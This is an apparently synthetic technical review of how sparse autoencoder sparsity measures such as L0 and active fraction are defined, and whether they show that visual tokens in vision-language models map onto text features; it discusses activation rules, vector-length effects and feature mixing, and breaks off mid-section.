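# Sparsity of sparse autoencoder features as a test of whether visual representations map onto language-model features

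## Vision-language models and sparse autoencoders

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Many start as two separate networks, one trained on images and one on text, which developers join with a small trained connector. This can work well even when the language model has never processed an image, so researchers have asked whether the model uses the same internal features for a picture of a dog as for the word "dog". They can study this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned directions. If an SAE trained only on text needs about as few directions to describe an image as a sentence, some researchers take that as a sign that the model represents the image with language features.

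### From image to visual tokens

A language model works on vectors. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers. For an image, a vision encoder typically outputs one vector for each small patch. These vectors have their own length and coordinate system, so an adapter has to convert them before the language model can use them.

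*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The encoder turns the image into vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and the adapter maps each one to a visual token $p_i$, a vector of length $d$. The language model receives the sequence $[p_1, \dots, p_n, e_1, \dots, e_m]$, where the $e$'s are ordinary text embeddings. In the simplest case the adapter is a single linear layer, $p_i = Wv_i + b$; other designs use a small multi-layer network or an attention module. A visual token has the same length as a word embedding but need not equal the embedding of any word.

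The language model then passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there. Leaving out normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update for layer $\ell$ as

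$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention output has gone in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. By the middle of the model, the vector at an image position is the adapter's output plus everything that the earlier layers have written on top of it, so it makes sense to ask at which layer, if any, a visual token comes to resemble text.

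Training on pairs of images and captions adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the correct caption. If all the weights can change, the language model may learn new computations for images, and a good caption is then weak evidence about its old text features. If the encoder and the language model are frozen, gradient descent can change only the adapter, so any success with images has to come from computations that the language model learned from text. Freezing the language model also means that an SAE trained on its text activations still describes the same network.

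The adapter does all of the *learned* translation, but the frozen layers transform its output further. The adapter must also place visual tokens in the language model's vector space, but text occupies only part of that space. The caption loss rewards good captions wherever in the space the visual tokens lie, so whether they lie on directions that text also uses is an empirical question.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

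The case for SAEs rests on two hypotheses. The first is that a model represents many concepts as directions in its activation space, so that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present. The second, superposition, is that the model stores many more of these features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, so features can overlap slightly without much interference if few are present at once. Barez and colleagues treat both hypotheses as useful but unproven, because some representations are clearly not linear and neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts can arise without superposition.

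An SAE tries to undo the overlap. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, it takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, gives each hidden unit a non-negative number, and an activation rule $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each nonzero number by that unit's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), adds the results, and adds a fixed bias vector. The autoencoder has many more hidden units than $x$ has dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues call the units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concept that the language model is supposed to contain. The distinction matters because a latent can fail to capture any feature.

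Training minimises a loss with two parts. In the early version,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1,$$

the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values. A larger $\lambda$ yields fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The quantity of real interest is the number of non-zero latents, known as L0, but a count stays flat under small changes in the weights and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The L1 penalty stands in for it, at a price. It charges for the size of each value, and so it pushes down the values even of latents that ought to be strongly active, a bias known as shrinkage.

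Later designs control the count more directly. Here $a_i$ is the encoder's output for latent $i$ before the activation rule. The last column of the table shows a worked example with made-up values for four latents and two tokens, where $k = 2$ and every latent has a threshold of 0.5. The first token has $a = (5, 3, 2.5, -1)$ and the second has $a = (4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1)$.

| Rule | Value of latent $i$ | Main training loss | Active latents, first and second token |
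|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | $\max(0, a_i)$ | reconstruction error + $\lambda \times$ sum of values | 3 and 4 |
| TopK | $a_i$ if among the token's $k$ largest, otherwise 0 | reconstruction error | 2 and 2 |
| BatchTopK | $a_i$ if among the $nk$ largest in a batch of $n$ tokens, otherwise 0 | reconstruction error | 3 and 1 |
| JumpReLU | $a_i$ if above a learned threshold $\theta_i$, otherwise 0 | reconstruction error + $\lambda \times$ number of active latents | 3 and 1 |

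Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted TopK because it sets the number of active latents directly and needs no penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shares the active latents across a batch, so that a complex token can use more of them than a simple one. After training, a BatchTopK autoencoder uses a single fixed threshold, so that the result for one token does not depend on the others in its batch. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learns a separate threshold for each latent. It penalises the number of active latents itself, using an approximate gradient to get around the flatness problem. The choice of rule matters for the sparsity test because a TopK autoencoder activates the same number of latents on every token, text or image, whereas under a fixed threshold the number can change when the input is unusual.

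Even on text, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well with few active latents even if those latents are not meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely wide autoencoder that activates one latent per token. It would have a latent for every possible vector, so it would reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure.

Researchers also look at what the latents respond to. Training doesn't name the latents, so an automated pipeline labels each one by collecting the passages on which it fires most strongly and having a language model describe what they have in common. These labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "all instances of 'stop'" earned a high score because the scoring method gave little weight to cases where the explanation predicted activity but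 the unit did not fire. This problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their latents become more specific. The labels also come only from text, so applying one to a visual token assumes that the latent means the same thing for images.

### Where the question came from

The idea that images might map onto a language model's existing features owes much to an experiment by Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. Their method, LiMBeR, connects a frozen image encoder to GPT-J, a frozen text-only language model with 6 billion parameters, through one linear layer trained on captions. They reasoned that a linear map can do little more than rotate, stretch and shift a space, so if one is enough for GPT-J to describe pictures, the two networks must already organise concepts in similar ways.

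This was enough, at least when the image encoder was CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions and supplied 144 visual tokens per image. On the COCO captioning benchmark, the CLIP version scored 54.9 on CIDEr-D, a measure of overlap with human captions. MAGMA, a comparison model whose training also adjusted the image encoder and added small trainable modules to the language model, scored 47.5. Encoders with random weights scored about 5, so the CLIP version's score did not come simply from the language model generating plausible captions.

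The result for BEIT, an encoder trained on images alone, is more revealing. It scored 22.3, well above random and well below CLIP. On photographs of animals, captions from the CLIP version named the right animal 59% of the time and captions from the BEIT version 13%. When the BEIT version was wrong, though, it usually named a similar animal. In question answering with four worked examples in the prompt it did worse than GPT-J with no image at all, 31.7% against 37.0%. Further training of BEIT on image classification, which uses word categories as its targets, lifted the captioning score to 51.0. What crosses the linear map from a purely visual encoder is mostly coarse: habitat, general appearance, kind of object. The finer match with words seems to depend on an encoder that has already learned from language, which means that with CLIP some of the translating happened before anyone trained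 an adapter. (The encoders also supplied different numbers of visual tokens, which Merullo and colleagues did not control for.)

All of this evidence comes from the model's output. LiMBeR shows that GPT-J can use the visual tokens, but not which internal features it uses to do so.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. Although the SAEs were trained only on text, some latents also responded to images. One that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages also fired on photographs of it. The team called image activations "*dramatically* off-distribution" for the SAE and took the result as a hopeful sign that SAE findings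 carry over to new kinds of input.

That is good evidence that latents of this sort exist. It doesn't show how common they are, because the team picked the image examples by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. The evidence also doesn't transfer directly to the LiMBeR setting, because Claude 3 Sonnet was already a multimodal model, and training on images and text together could have shaped its internal features. A shared bridge feature is much less surprising there than in a frozen text model that receives images through a linear adapter.

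In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a vision-language model. They used a linear adapter to connect a frozen CLIP encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small frozen language model from Google. The adapter delivers 256 visual tokens per image, and they ran existing text SAEs on those tokens layer by layer. They measured sparsity by the active fraction, the share of latents that fire. They argue that comparable active fractions on visual tokens and text would suggest that the visual representations "have mapped to the language model features".

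### What "mapping onto a language feature" could mean

The active fraction measures only how many latents fire, so two tokens can each activate sixty latents and share none. Whether sparsity is evidence that visual representations map onto language-model features depends on what "map onto" means. Researchers have used at least four criteria, and a representation can meet some without meeting others.

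The easiest test is whether an image and a text about the same thing activate the same latent. The result depends partly on the SAE's size. Templeton and colleagues found a "San Francisco" latent in their smallest SAE that corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest, so a photograph and a sentence that share a latent in a small SAE may activate different ones in a large SAE. It also depends on chance, since according to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents.

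A stricter criterion is that the concept has the same direction in both modalities. One can test this by estimating the direction that separates dog pictures from other pictures, doing the same for sentences, and measuring the angle between the two. A shared latent does not show that the directions match. A latent fires whenever the input has a large enough component along its encoder weights, regardless of the input's other components, so two vectors that point in quite different directions can activate the same latent.

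A test of shared meaning checks whether words that fit the internal vector also fit the picture. These words can come from text labels on latents. Krojer and colleagues instead search a large store of vectors from real sentences for the ones closest to a visual token, then have a judge model decide whether the corresponding words suit that part of the image. Even the closest text vector may be some distance from the visual token, so the words can fit the image even when the two representations are considerably far apart.

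Finally, an image and a text may share a feature in the sense that it affects the model's behaviour in the same way for both. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that must influence the model's behaviour as well as track a concept. The standard test is to intervene on the latent. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge, which shows that the latent affects what the model writes. To show that an image uses the same feature in this sense, one would have to suppress or strengthen the latent at the visual tokens and find that the model's description of the picture changes as its handling of the corresponding text does.

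## How feature sparsity is defined and measured

The sparsity test starts with L0, the count of non-zero latents in a single token's code $f(x)$:

$$L_0(x) = \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 = \#\{\, j : f_j(x) \neq 0 \,\}.$$

Researchers usually report the mean over many tokens. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues averaged over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, leaving out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. Dividing the mean by the number of latents, $d_{\text{sae}}$, gives the active fraction:

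$$S = \frac{1}{d_{\text{sae}}}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_0(x_i)\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. If 256 visual tokens each activate 100 latents in an SAE with 16,384, the active fraction is 100/16,384, or 0.61%.

The percentage of latents that are active is not comparable between SAEs of different sizes. A hundred active latents make up 0.61% of the narrowest Gemma Scope SAE and 0.0095% of the widest, which has 1,048,576 latents. Adding latents that never fire would lower the active fraction of any SAE without changing how it represents any input. A comparison of images with text therefore needs to use the same SAE for both. Then $d_{\text{sae}}$ cancels, and comparing active fractions is the same as comparing mean L0.

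A few extreme tokens can also raise the mean well above the typical value. If 255 visual tokens activate 50 latents each and one activates 12,850, the mean is 100, twice the typical value. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP's image encoder and found that L0 varied a lot from patch to patch and was higher near the centre of the picture. A median, or a plot of the whole distribution, would show whether a high mean comes from most of the tokens or only a handful.

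### The word "sparsity"

Papers on this topic often use "sparsity" as the name for $S$, which falls as fewer latents fire and the code gets sparser. When Venhoff and colleagues write that reconstruction error and sparsity both decrease in the middle-to-late layers, they mean that fewer latents fire there. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines sparsity by the same average but uses the word in the opposite sense, describing visual tokens with many active latents as having "low feature sparsity". From here on, "sparser" always means that fewer latents fire, and $S$ is always the active fraction.

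Some papers use "sparsity" for a different quantity. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), it means the share of images on which a given latent fires. This describes one latent across many inputs, whereas L0 counts the latents active on a single input. The older sparse coding literature has separate names for the two properties. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) defines population sparsity as the property that only a few features describe each sample, and lifetime sparsity as the property that each feature describes only a few samples. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) credits the distinction to Willmore and Tolhurst (2001).

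### Tokens, images and datasets

Sparsity can be measured from a table with one row per token and one column per latent, where an entry is 1 if the latent fires on the token and 0 otherwise. The sum of a row is that token's L0, and the sum of a column divided by the number of tokens is that latent's firing frequency $p_j$. The number of columns containing at least one 1 is the number of distinct latents that fire on the image.

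The active fraction is the share of 1s in the whole table. It therefore equals the average firing frequency, $S = \frac{1}{d_{\text{sae}}}\sum_j p_j$, as well as the average L0 divided by $d_{\text{sae}}$. It says nothing about how the 1s are arranged. Here are three arrangements for the image from the earlier example, with 256 visual tokens and 100 active latents on each:

| Which latents the tokens activate | Active fraction | Distinct latents in the image | Firing frequency within the image |
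|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 on every token | 0.61% | 100 | 100% for those latents, 0% for the rest |
| 100 at random for each token | 0.61% | about 13,000 | usually between 0 and 4 tokens in 256 |
| Spread as evenly as possible | 0.61% | 16,384 | 1 or 2 tokens in 256 for every latent |

The last row is possible because 256 × 100 is 25,600, which is more than the size of the dictionary. In general, the distinct count is at least the largest L0 of any token and at most the smaller of the sum of the L0s and the dictionary size.

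These patterns have the same active fraction but would mean very different things. A hundred latents that fire on every patch of every image might only indicate that the token is visual. If every latent in the dictionary fires somewhere in a single photograph, it is hard to believe that each one detects its own concept.

Venhoff and colleagues describe their measure as the fraction of "distinct language features" that activate at each layer. But their formula averages the per-token counts, so a latent that fires on 200 patches is counted 200 times before the division by $N$. A measure of distinct latents would merge the tokens' sets of active latents before counting. The active fraction they plot gives no upper limit on how much of the dictionary an image uses.

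Averaging per token makes it easier to compare inputs of different lengths. A distinct count tends to grow with the number of tokens, so a 256-token image would probably use more distinct latents than a 40-token caption even if both were equally sparse per token. A fair comparison of distinct counts would need equal numbers of tokens. It is sensible to report both quantities, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) does for images by plotting activation counts and the number of distinct active features across patches in separate histograms.

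Firing frequency also depends on the unit counted. A latent that fires on exactly one patch of every image has a frequency of 100% if one counts images, as Lim and colleagues do, and would look like a constant background signal. Counting visual tokens instead gives a frequency of 0.39%, which would make the same latent look rare and specific.

*Jumping Ahead* found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tend to have more latents that fire on over 10% of text tokens than another design does, and that these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of an SAE with about 131,000 latents. Even 79 such latents, or about 0.06%, would add about 8 or more to the mean L0, which is about a sixth of the total for an SAE with a mean L0 of 50. Venhoff and colleagues remove frequently firing latents before they check whether text labels fit an image, but their formula for $S$ does not exclude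 these latents. A difference in $S$ between images and text could therefore come partly from latents the researchers consider uninterpretable.

Changing the unit after counting can also make a large gap disappear. Joseph and colleagues report 300 to 700 active latents per patch in CLIP, against an average of 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2, a text-only language model. Each SAE was run on activations from the model it was trained on, so this comparison does not test a text SAE on images. *Prisma* (2025), which presents a software toolkit for this kind of work, points out that CLIP processes about 50 patches where GPT-2 processes 1,024 tokens, roughly a 20-fold difference. Dividing 500 latents per patch by 20 gives 25, within the usual range for language.

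That calculation compares the total activity in one image with the total activity in a full GPT-2 context window of 1,024 tokens, which is far more text than a description of one picture. With a 50-token caption instead, there would be no factor to divide by, and the gap would still be at least tenfold. *Prisma* applies similar adjustments to another vision SAE and reduces the count from 122,631 active latents on a single summary token to about 120. The paper treats the difference between modalities as an open question, which seems right, because an adjustment that can shrink a number a thousandfold needs a strong independent justification.

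### The notation in the published formula

The formula of Venhoff and colleagues contains a small error that can confuse anyone who tries to reproduce it. They write the count as $\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(V_l^i) \rVert_0$, where $V_l^i$ is visual token $i$ at layer $l$, and they define $\mathrm{SAE}_l$ as the whole encode-decode operation. Read literally, this counts the non-zero entries of the reconstructed vector, which is in the language model's own space and has practically no entries that are exactly zero. Gemma-2-2b's vectors have 2,304 entries, so with a 16,384-latent SAE the literal formula would give 2,304/16,384, or 14%, for every token at every layer.

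Their plotted values change from layer to layer, and the caption describes them as the fraction of non-zero feature activations, so they evidently counted latents and the slip is only in the notation. Kravets and colleagues write the formula correctly, with the encoder $E_l$ in place of $\mathrm{SAE}_l$:

$$S_l = \frac{1}{d_{\text{sae}}}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert E_l(e_{v,i}^{\,l}) \rVert_0,$$

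where $e_{v,i}^{\,l}$ is visual token $i$ at layer $l$. The reconstruction error does need the full encode-decode operation, because it compares the rebuilt vector with the original. This may be how the symbol ended up in both formulas.

### What the count leaves out

L0 counts a latent with a value of 0.001 the same as one with a value of 50. For this reason, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider it unsuited to most practical purposes and completely inappropriate for noisy data, which contain many tiny non-zero values. A common fix is to count only values above a threshold, but the result then depends heavily on the threshold. JumpReLU SAEs set values below a learned threshold to zero, so their L0 is less affected by tiny values than that of a plain ReLU SAE.

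Several other measures take account of how strong the values are. One is the L1 sum from the SAE training loss, $\lVert c \rVert_1 = \sum_j c_j$ for a code $c$ with $m$ non-negative entries. The Hoyer index compares this sum with the vector's ordinary length, $\lVert c \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}$:

$$\text{Hoyer}(c) = \frac{\sqrt{m} - \lVert c \rVert_1 / \lVert c \rVert_2}{\sqrt{m} - 1}.$$

It is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, sorts the entries from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(m)}$, and computes

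$$\text{Gini}(c) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\lVert c \rVert_1}\left(\frac{m - k + \frac{1}{2}}{m}\right).$$

The first two rows of the table show codes over eight latents, each with four active. In the first code, the four active latents are equally strong. In the second, one latent has three quarters of the total activation. The third row is the first code with every value doubled.

| Code | L0 | L1 | Hoyer | Gini |
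|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 12 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| (9, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 12 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| (6, 6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 24 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

For the first code, $\lVert c \rVert_2$ is 6, so the Hoyer index is $(2.83 - 12/6)/1.83 = 0.45$. For the second, $\lVert c \rVert_2$ is $\sqrt{84} \approx 9.17$, which raises the index to 0.83. Both codes have the same L0 and the same L1. The first and third codes differ only in scale, but their L1 values are different.

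L1 is sensitive to scale, which makes it a poor choice for comparing modalities, since the vectors for visual and text tokens can differ in length. It also makes SAEs hard to compare. *Jumping Ahead* points out that scaling down the encoder and scaling up the decoder to match can make L1 arbitrarily small without changing the number of active latents or the reconstruction. Training usually prevents this by fixing the length of the decoder directions at 1.

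Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen sparsity measures against six criteria, four of them from an early analysis of unequal wealth. Measured sparsity should fall when some value moves from a large entry to a smaller one ("Robin Hood") or when every entry rises by the same amount. It should rise when one entry becomes enormous or when the list gains zeros. Multiplying every entry by a constant or duplicating the whole list should not change it. Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. The Hoyer index fails only on duplication, which doesn't matter for codes of a fixed length. L0 meets two of the criteria and L1 meets one.

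The Gini index is less useful for SAEs than this suggests, because a wide SAE's code consists almost entirely of zeros, which dominate the result. With 100 of 16,384 latents active, the index can range only from 0.994, when the active latents share the total evenly, to 1. The Hoyer index has a somewhat wider range, from 0.93 to 1. Computing either index over the active latents alone restores the full range, but the result then doesn't reflect how many latents fire, so it would have to be reported alongside L0 rather than replace it.

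These indices are more useful where exact zeros are rare. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) applies both to a language model's raw hidden states, where L0 would be close to the full dimension on every input. Such results concern the hidden state's coordinates and don't automatically carry over to SAE latents. The direction of the scale also needs checking, because *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a "Hoyer density" that is 0 for the most concentrated case and 1 for the most uniform. The paper applies this measure to one latent across many samples, so it measures lifetime sparsity.

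One can also express concentration as an effective number of active latents, $\exp(-\sum_j q_j \log q_j)$, where $q_j$ is the value of latent $j$ divided by the total. This number is 4 for the first code in the table and about 2.3 for the second. Lieberum and colleagues use a version that weights each latent by its estimated effect on the model's score for the correct next word, so a strongly active latent with no influence on the output adds little to the count. An image position has no correct next word, so a version for visual tokens would need some other target, perhaps the caption.

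The number of active latents is not necessarily the number of concepts in an input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations in which 11 known features were active on average, and trained SAEs to use 5, 11 or 18 latents per input. Only the SAE using 11 recovered the features correctly. At 5, the latents were mixtures of features that tend to occur together. An image with a low L0 could therefore contain few concepts, or it could contain many that the SAE has mixed into a few latents.

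Two tokens can have the same L0 and no latents in common, which is the more serious limitation when asking whether features are shared. Every other sparsity measure has this limitation too, because Hurley and Rickard require any such measure to give the same result when the entries are shuffled.

Only statistics recorded separately for each latent show which latents are active. One is firing frequency, provided that researchers compare it latent by latent. A histogram of frequencies shows whether a few latents do most of the firing but, again, not which ones. Another is energy, which *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) defines as a latent's average value over a dataset. It equals the latent's firing frequency multiplied by its average strength when it fires.

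Weighting latents by energy can give a considerably different picture from counting them with L0. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on the outputs of the image-text model SigLIP2, the top 512 latents had about 99% of the total energy. When the SAE was trained five times from different random starting points and the latents were matched across runs, their average similarity was only 0.16 over the whole dictionary but 0.92 among the 512 most energetic latents. L0 counts every active latent equally, however weakly it fires, so it gives the unstable latents the same weight as the stable ones whenever they are active.

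## What makes the number of active features rise or fall

An image and a sentence can differ in L0, the number of active features, for reasons unrelated to their meaning. L0 depends on the SAE's activation rule, the length of the input vector, the sparsity level the SAE's developers chose, and how closely the input resembles the training data. Any of these can create or remove a difference in L0 between visual tokens and text, even if the language model's use of its features stays the same.

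### The activation rule

A TopK SAE fixes L0 in advance, so equal sparsity across modalities gives no information about the images. It also keeps only the $k$ largest latents, so strong latents can displace weaker ones. If $k$ is 50 and a few dozen latents activate strongly on everything that comes out of the adapter, they fill most of the 50 places, and a latent for "dog" can be zero even though the token has a clear component in the dog direction.

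Under TopK, unfamiliar inputs can still differ from familiar ones in which latents fire. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on several layers of image classifiers and stored the average code for each class of training image. They compared each new image's code with the average for its predicted class, using cosine similarity, and treated a low similarity as a sign that the image was unfamiliar. On a vision transformer, this method reached an average AUROC of 92.4 across eight sets of images with unfamiliar content, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. The best of seven existing methods reached 89.4, and L0 would have scored 50 because it was the same for every image.

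Venhoff and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs, which are JumpReLU SAEs, so the number of active features could vary. An SAE's name does not always show whether this number can vary. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B with a TopK rule, then replaced the rule with a threshold that lets 50 latents through on average. These SAEs still have "TopK" in their names, but their L0 varies from token to token.

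### The length of the input vector

Under a fixed threshold, latent $i$ fires when

$$w_i \cdot x + b_i > \theta_i,$$

where $w_i$ is its row of encoder weights, $b_i$ its bias and $\theta_i$ its threshold. Multiplying $x$ by a constant $c$ multiplies the first term by $c$ and leaves the other two alone. If the bias is zero, the latent now fires whenever $w_i \cdot x > \theta_i / c$. Doubling the length of a vector therefore has the same effect on the count as halving every threshold, although the vector still points in the same direction. A plain ReLU has no threshold, but a negative bias acts as one.

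The effect can be very large, because when an SAE has few active latents, its thresholds are far out in the tail of the distribution of $w_i \cdot x$. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and zero biases, and the values $w_i \cdot x$ for a typical text token are normally distributed around zero. If every threshold is 3 standard deviations above zero, each latent fires with probability 0.00135, and about 22 are active. For a vector twice as long, the same threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and about 1,095 latents fire.

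| Length relative to a typical text token | Threshold in standard deviations | Expected active latents | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 7 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 22 | 0.13% |
| 1.1 | 2.73 | 52 | 0.32% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1,095 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 4,493 | 27% |
| 40 | 0.075 | 7,702 | 47% |

A 10% difference in vector length can more than double the number of active features. The numbers in the table are not predictions for any actual SAE, because trained SAEs have nonzero biases and their encoder values may not be normally distributed. But the table does show that comparing L0 between modalities means little without knowing the vectors' lengths.

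Visual tokens are in fact much longer than text tokens in many models. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured both at the point where they enter the language model:

| Model | Visual tokens after the adapter (mean ± standard deviation) | Text embeddings (mean) | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 39.96 ± 45.58 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 56.88 ± 25.73 | 0.86 | 66 |
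| KimiVL | 4.78 ± 2.21 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 ± 2.03 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

In LLaVA-v1.5 the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a minority of very long tokens could account for much of an average L0. Krojer and colleagues found the same gap in all nine of the models they trained with frozen language models, often by a factor of 10 to 100. In each model, the longest visual token had large values spread across all of its several thousand coordinates. This matters for L0 because a vector whose length came from a few extreme coordinates would mainly affect latents with large weights on those coordinates. Neither team measured Gemma-2-2b, so the size of the gap in Venhoff and colleagues' model is unknown.

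The length of an activation vector affects the SAE more than the language model. In most current models, each attention module and each MLP first rescales its input to a standard length, so two vectors that differ only in length become nearly identical. An SAE on the residual stream receives them before this rescaling and may activate 22 latents on one and over a thousand on the other. The scaling that SAE developers apply in training does not remove the problem. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations at a given layer by one fixed number and afterwards built that number into the SAE's weights. If a token's vector is five times as long as the average text token's, it still is after the division.

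The length gap can also shrink with depth, which would lower L0 from layer to layer. Suppose that visual tokens start with length 5 and text tokens with length 1, and that each of 26 layers adds an update of length 1 at right angles to the existing vector. The text token ends with length $\sqrt{1 + 26} \approx 5.2$ and the visual token with length $\sqrt{25 + 26} \approx 7.1$, so the ratio falls from 5 to 1.4. If the SAE at each layer has thresholds suited to the text at that layer, the expected number of active features for the visual token falls from about 4,500 to about 240, even though nothing in this example makes the token's direction more like text.

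Evidence on whether this happens is mixed. *HiViS* (2025), a paper on speeding up vision-language models, reports that visual tokens are much larger than text tokens in early layers but roughly the same size by the last layers. In a LLaVA-style model that Li and colleagues trained as a baseline, the gap persisted through the layers.

Li and colleagues also show that length affects how fast a token changes direction. If an update of length $C$ makes an angle $\phi$ with the current vector $h$, the vector turns by an angle $\theta_{\text{eff}}$ with

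$$\tan \theta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{C \sin\phi}{\lVert h \rVert + C\cos\phi}.$$

Adding an update of length 1 at right angles to a vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector has length 1, but by only 11 degrees if it has length 5. This fits Krojer and colleagues' finding that visual tokens in their frozen models often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their own input vectors through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The pattern does not hold in Ovis 2.5, which builds its visual tokens from a learned visual vocabulary. Li and colleagues found that its visual vectors were about 46 times as long as its text vectors, yet the two changed direction at nearly the same rate.

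A simple control would be to rescale each visual token's vector to the average length of text token vectors at that layer, just before the SAE encodes it, and count the active features again. This leaves the language model's computation unchanged. If the gap in L0 mostly disappears, vector length was the main cause. Venhoff and colleagues describe no such rescaling and report no vector lengths. One could also run the test on a model whose visual and text vectors have similar lengths. Li and colleagues built one by adding a normalisation layer after the adapter, with its initial scale set to the average length of the text embeddings. The lengths stayed close through all layers, and the average benchmark score rose from 59.0 to 62.0 with Llama-3.2-3B as the language model.

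### The sparsity chosen in training

The developers of a text SAE set its L0 on text, either directly through $k$ or indirectly through the penalty $\lambda$, so it is not a fixed baseline for images. Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs with different L0 for each location in the model, so two researchers who study the same layer can start from quite different text baselines.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to the right number of active latents, because it can favor an SAE that has learned the wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this using the artificial data in which 11 features are active on average. They built an SAE whose latents matched the true features exactly, limited it to 5 active latents, and compared it with an SAE trained under the same limit. The trained SAE had mixed correlated features together, yet its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct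 dictionary.

A case with two features shows how a wrong dictionary can win. Suppose that "beach" and "sea" are perpendicular directions, that each has strength $m$ when present, and that the SAE may activate only one latent per token. With the correct dictionary, a token that contains both features gets one of them rebuilt and the other left out, for an error of $m^2$. Now let the "beach" latent point halfway between the two directions. It rebuilds the combined token perfectly, at the cost of an error of $m^2/2$ when "beach" appears alone. If 30% of tokens contain both features and 20% contain only "beach", the average error is $0.3m^2$ for the correct dictionary and $0.1m^2$ for the mixed one. ("Sea" alone costs nothing in either case, because it keeps its own latent.)

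Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that in this kind of setting the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error. If the features overlap at all, mixing them slightly lowers the error, so gradient descent moves away from the correct solution even if it starts there. Features that tend not to occur together also get mixed, with a negative sign. In their experiments, an SAE with too high an L0 still learned many correct latents, whereas too low an L0 damaged all of them. Starting training at 20 active latents and lowering the number to 11 gave correct features, but starting at 2 and raising it to 11 left many latents wrong.

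Since nobody knows the true features of a real language model, they propose a test that needs only the decoder. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions should be more alike than those of clean latents. The test averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions:

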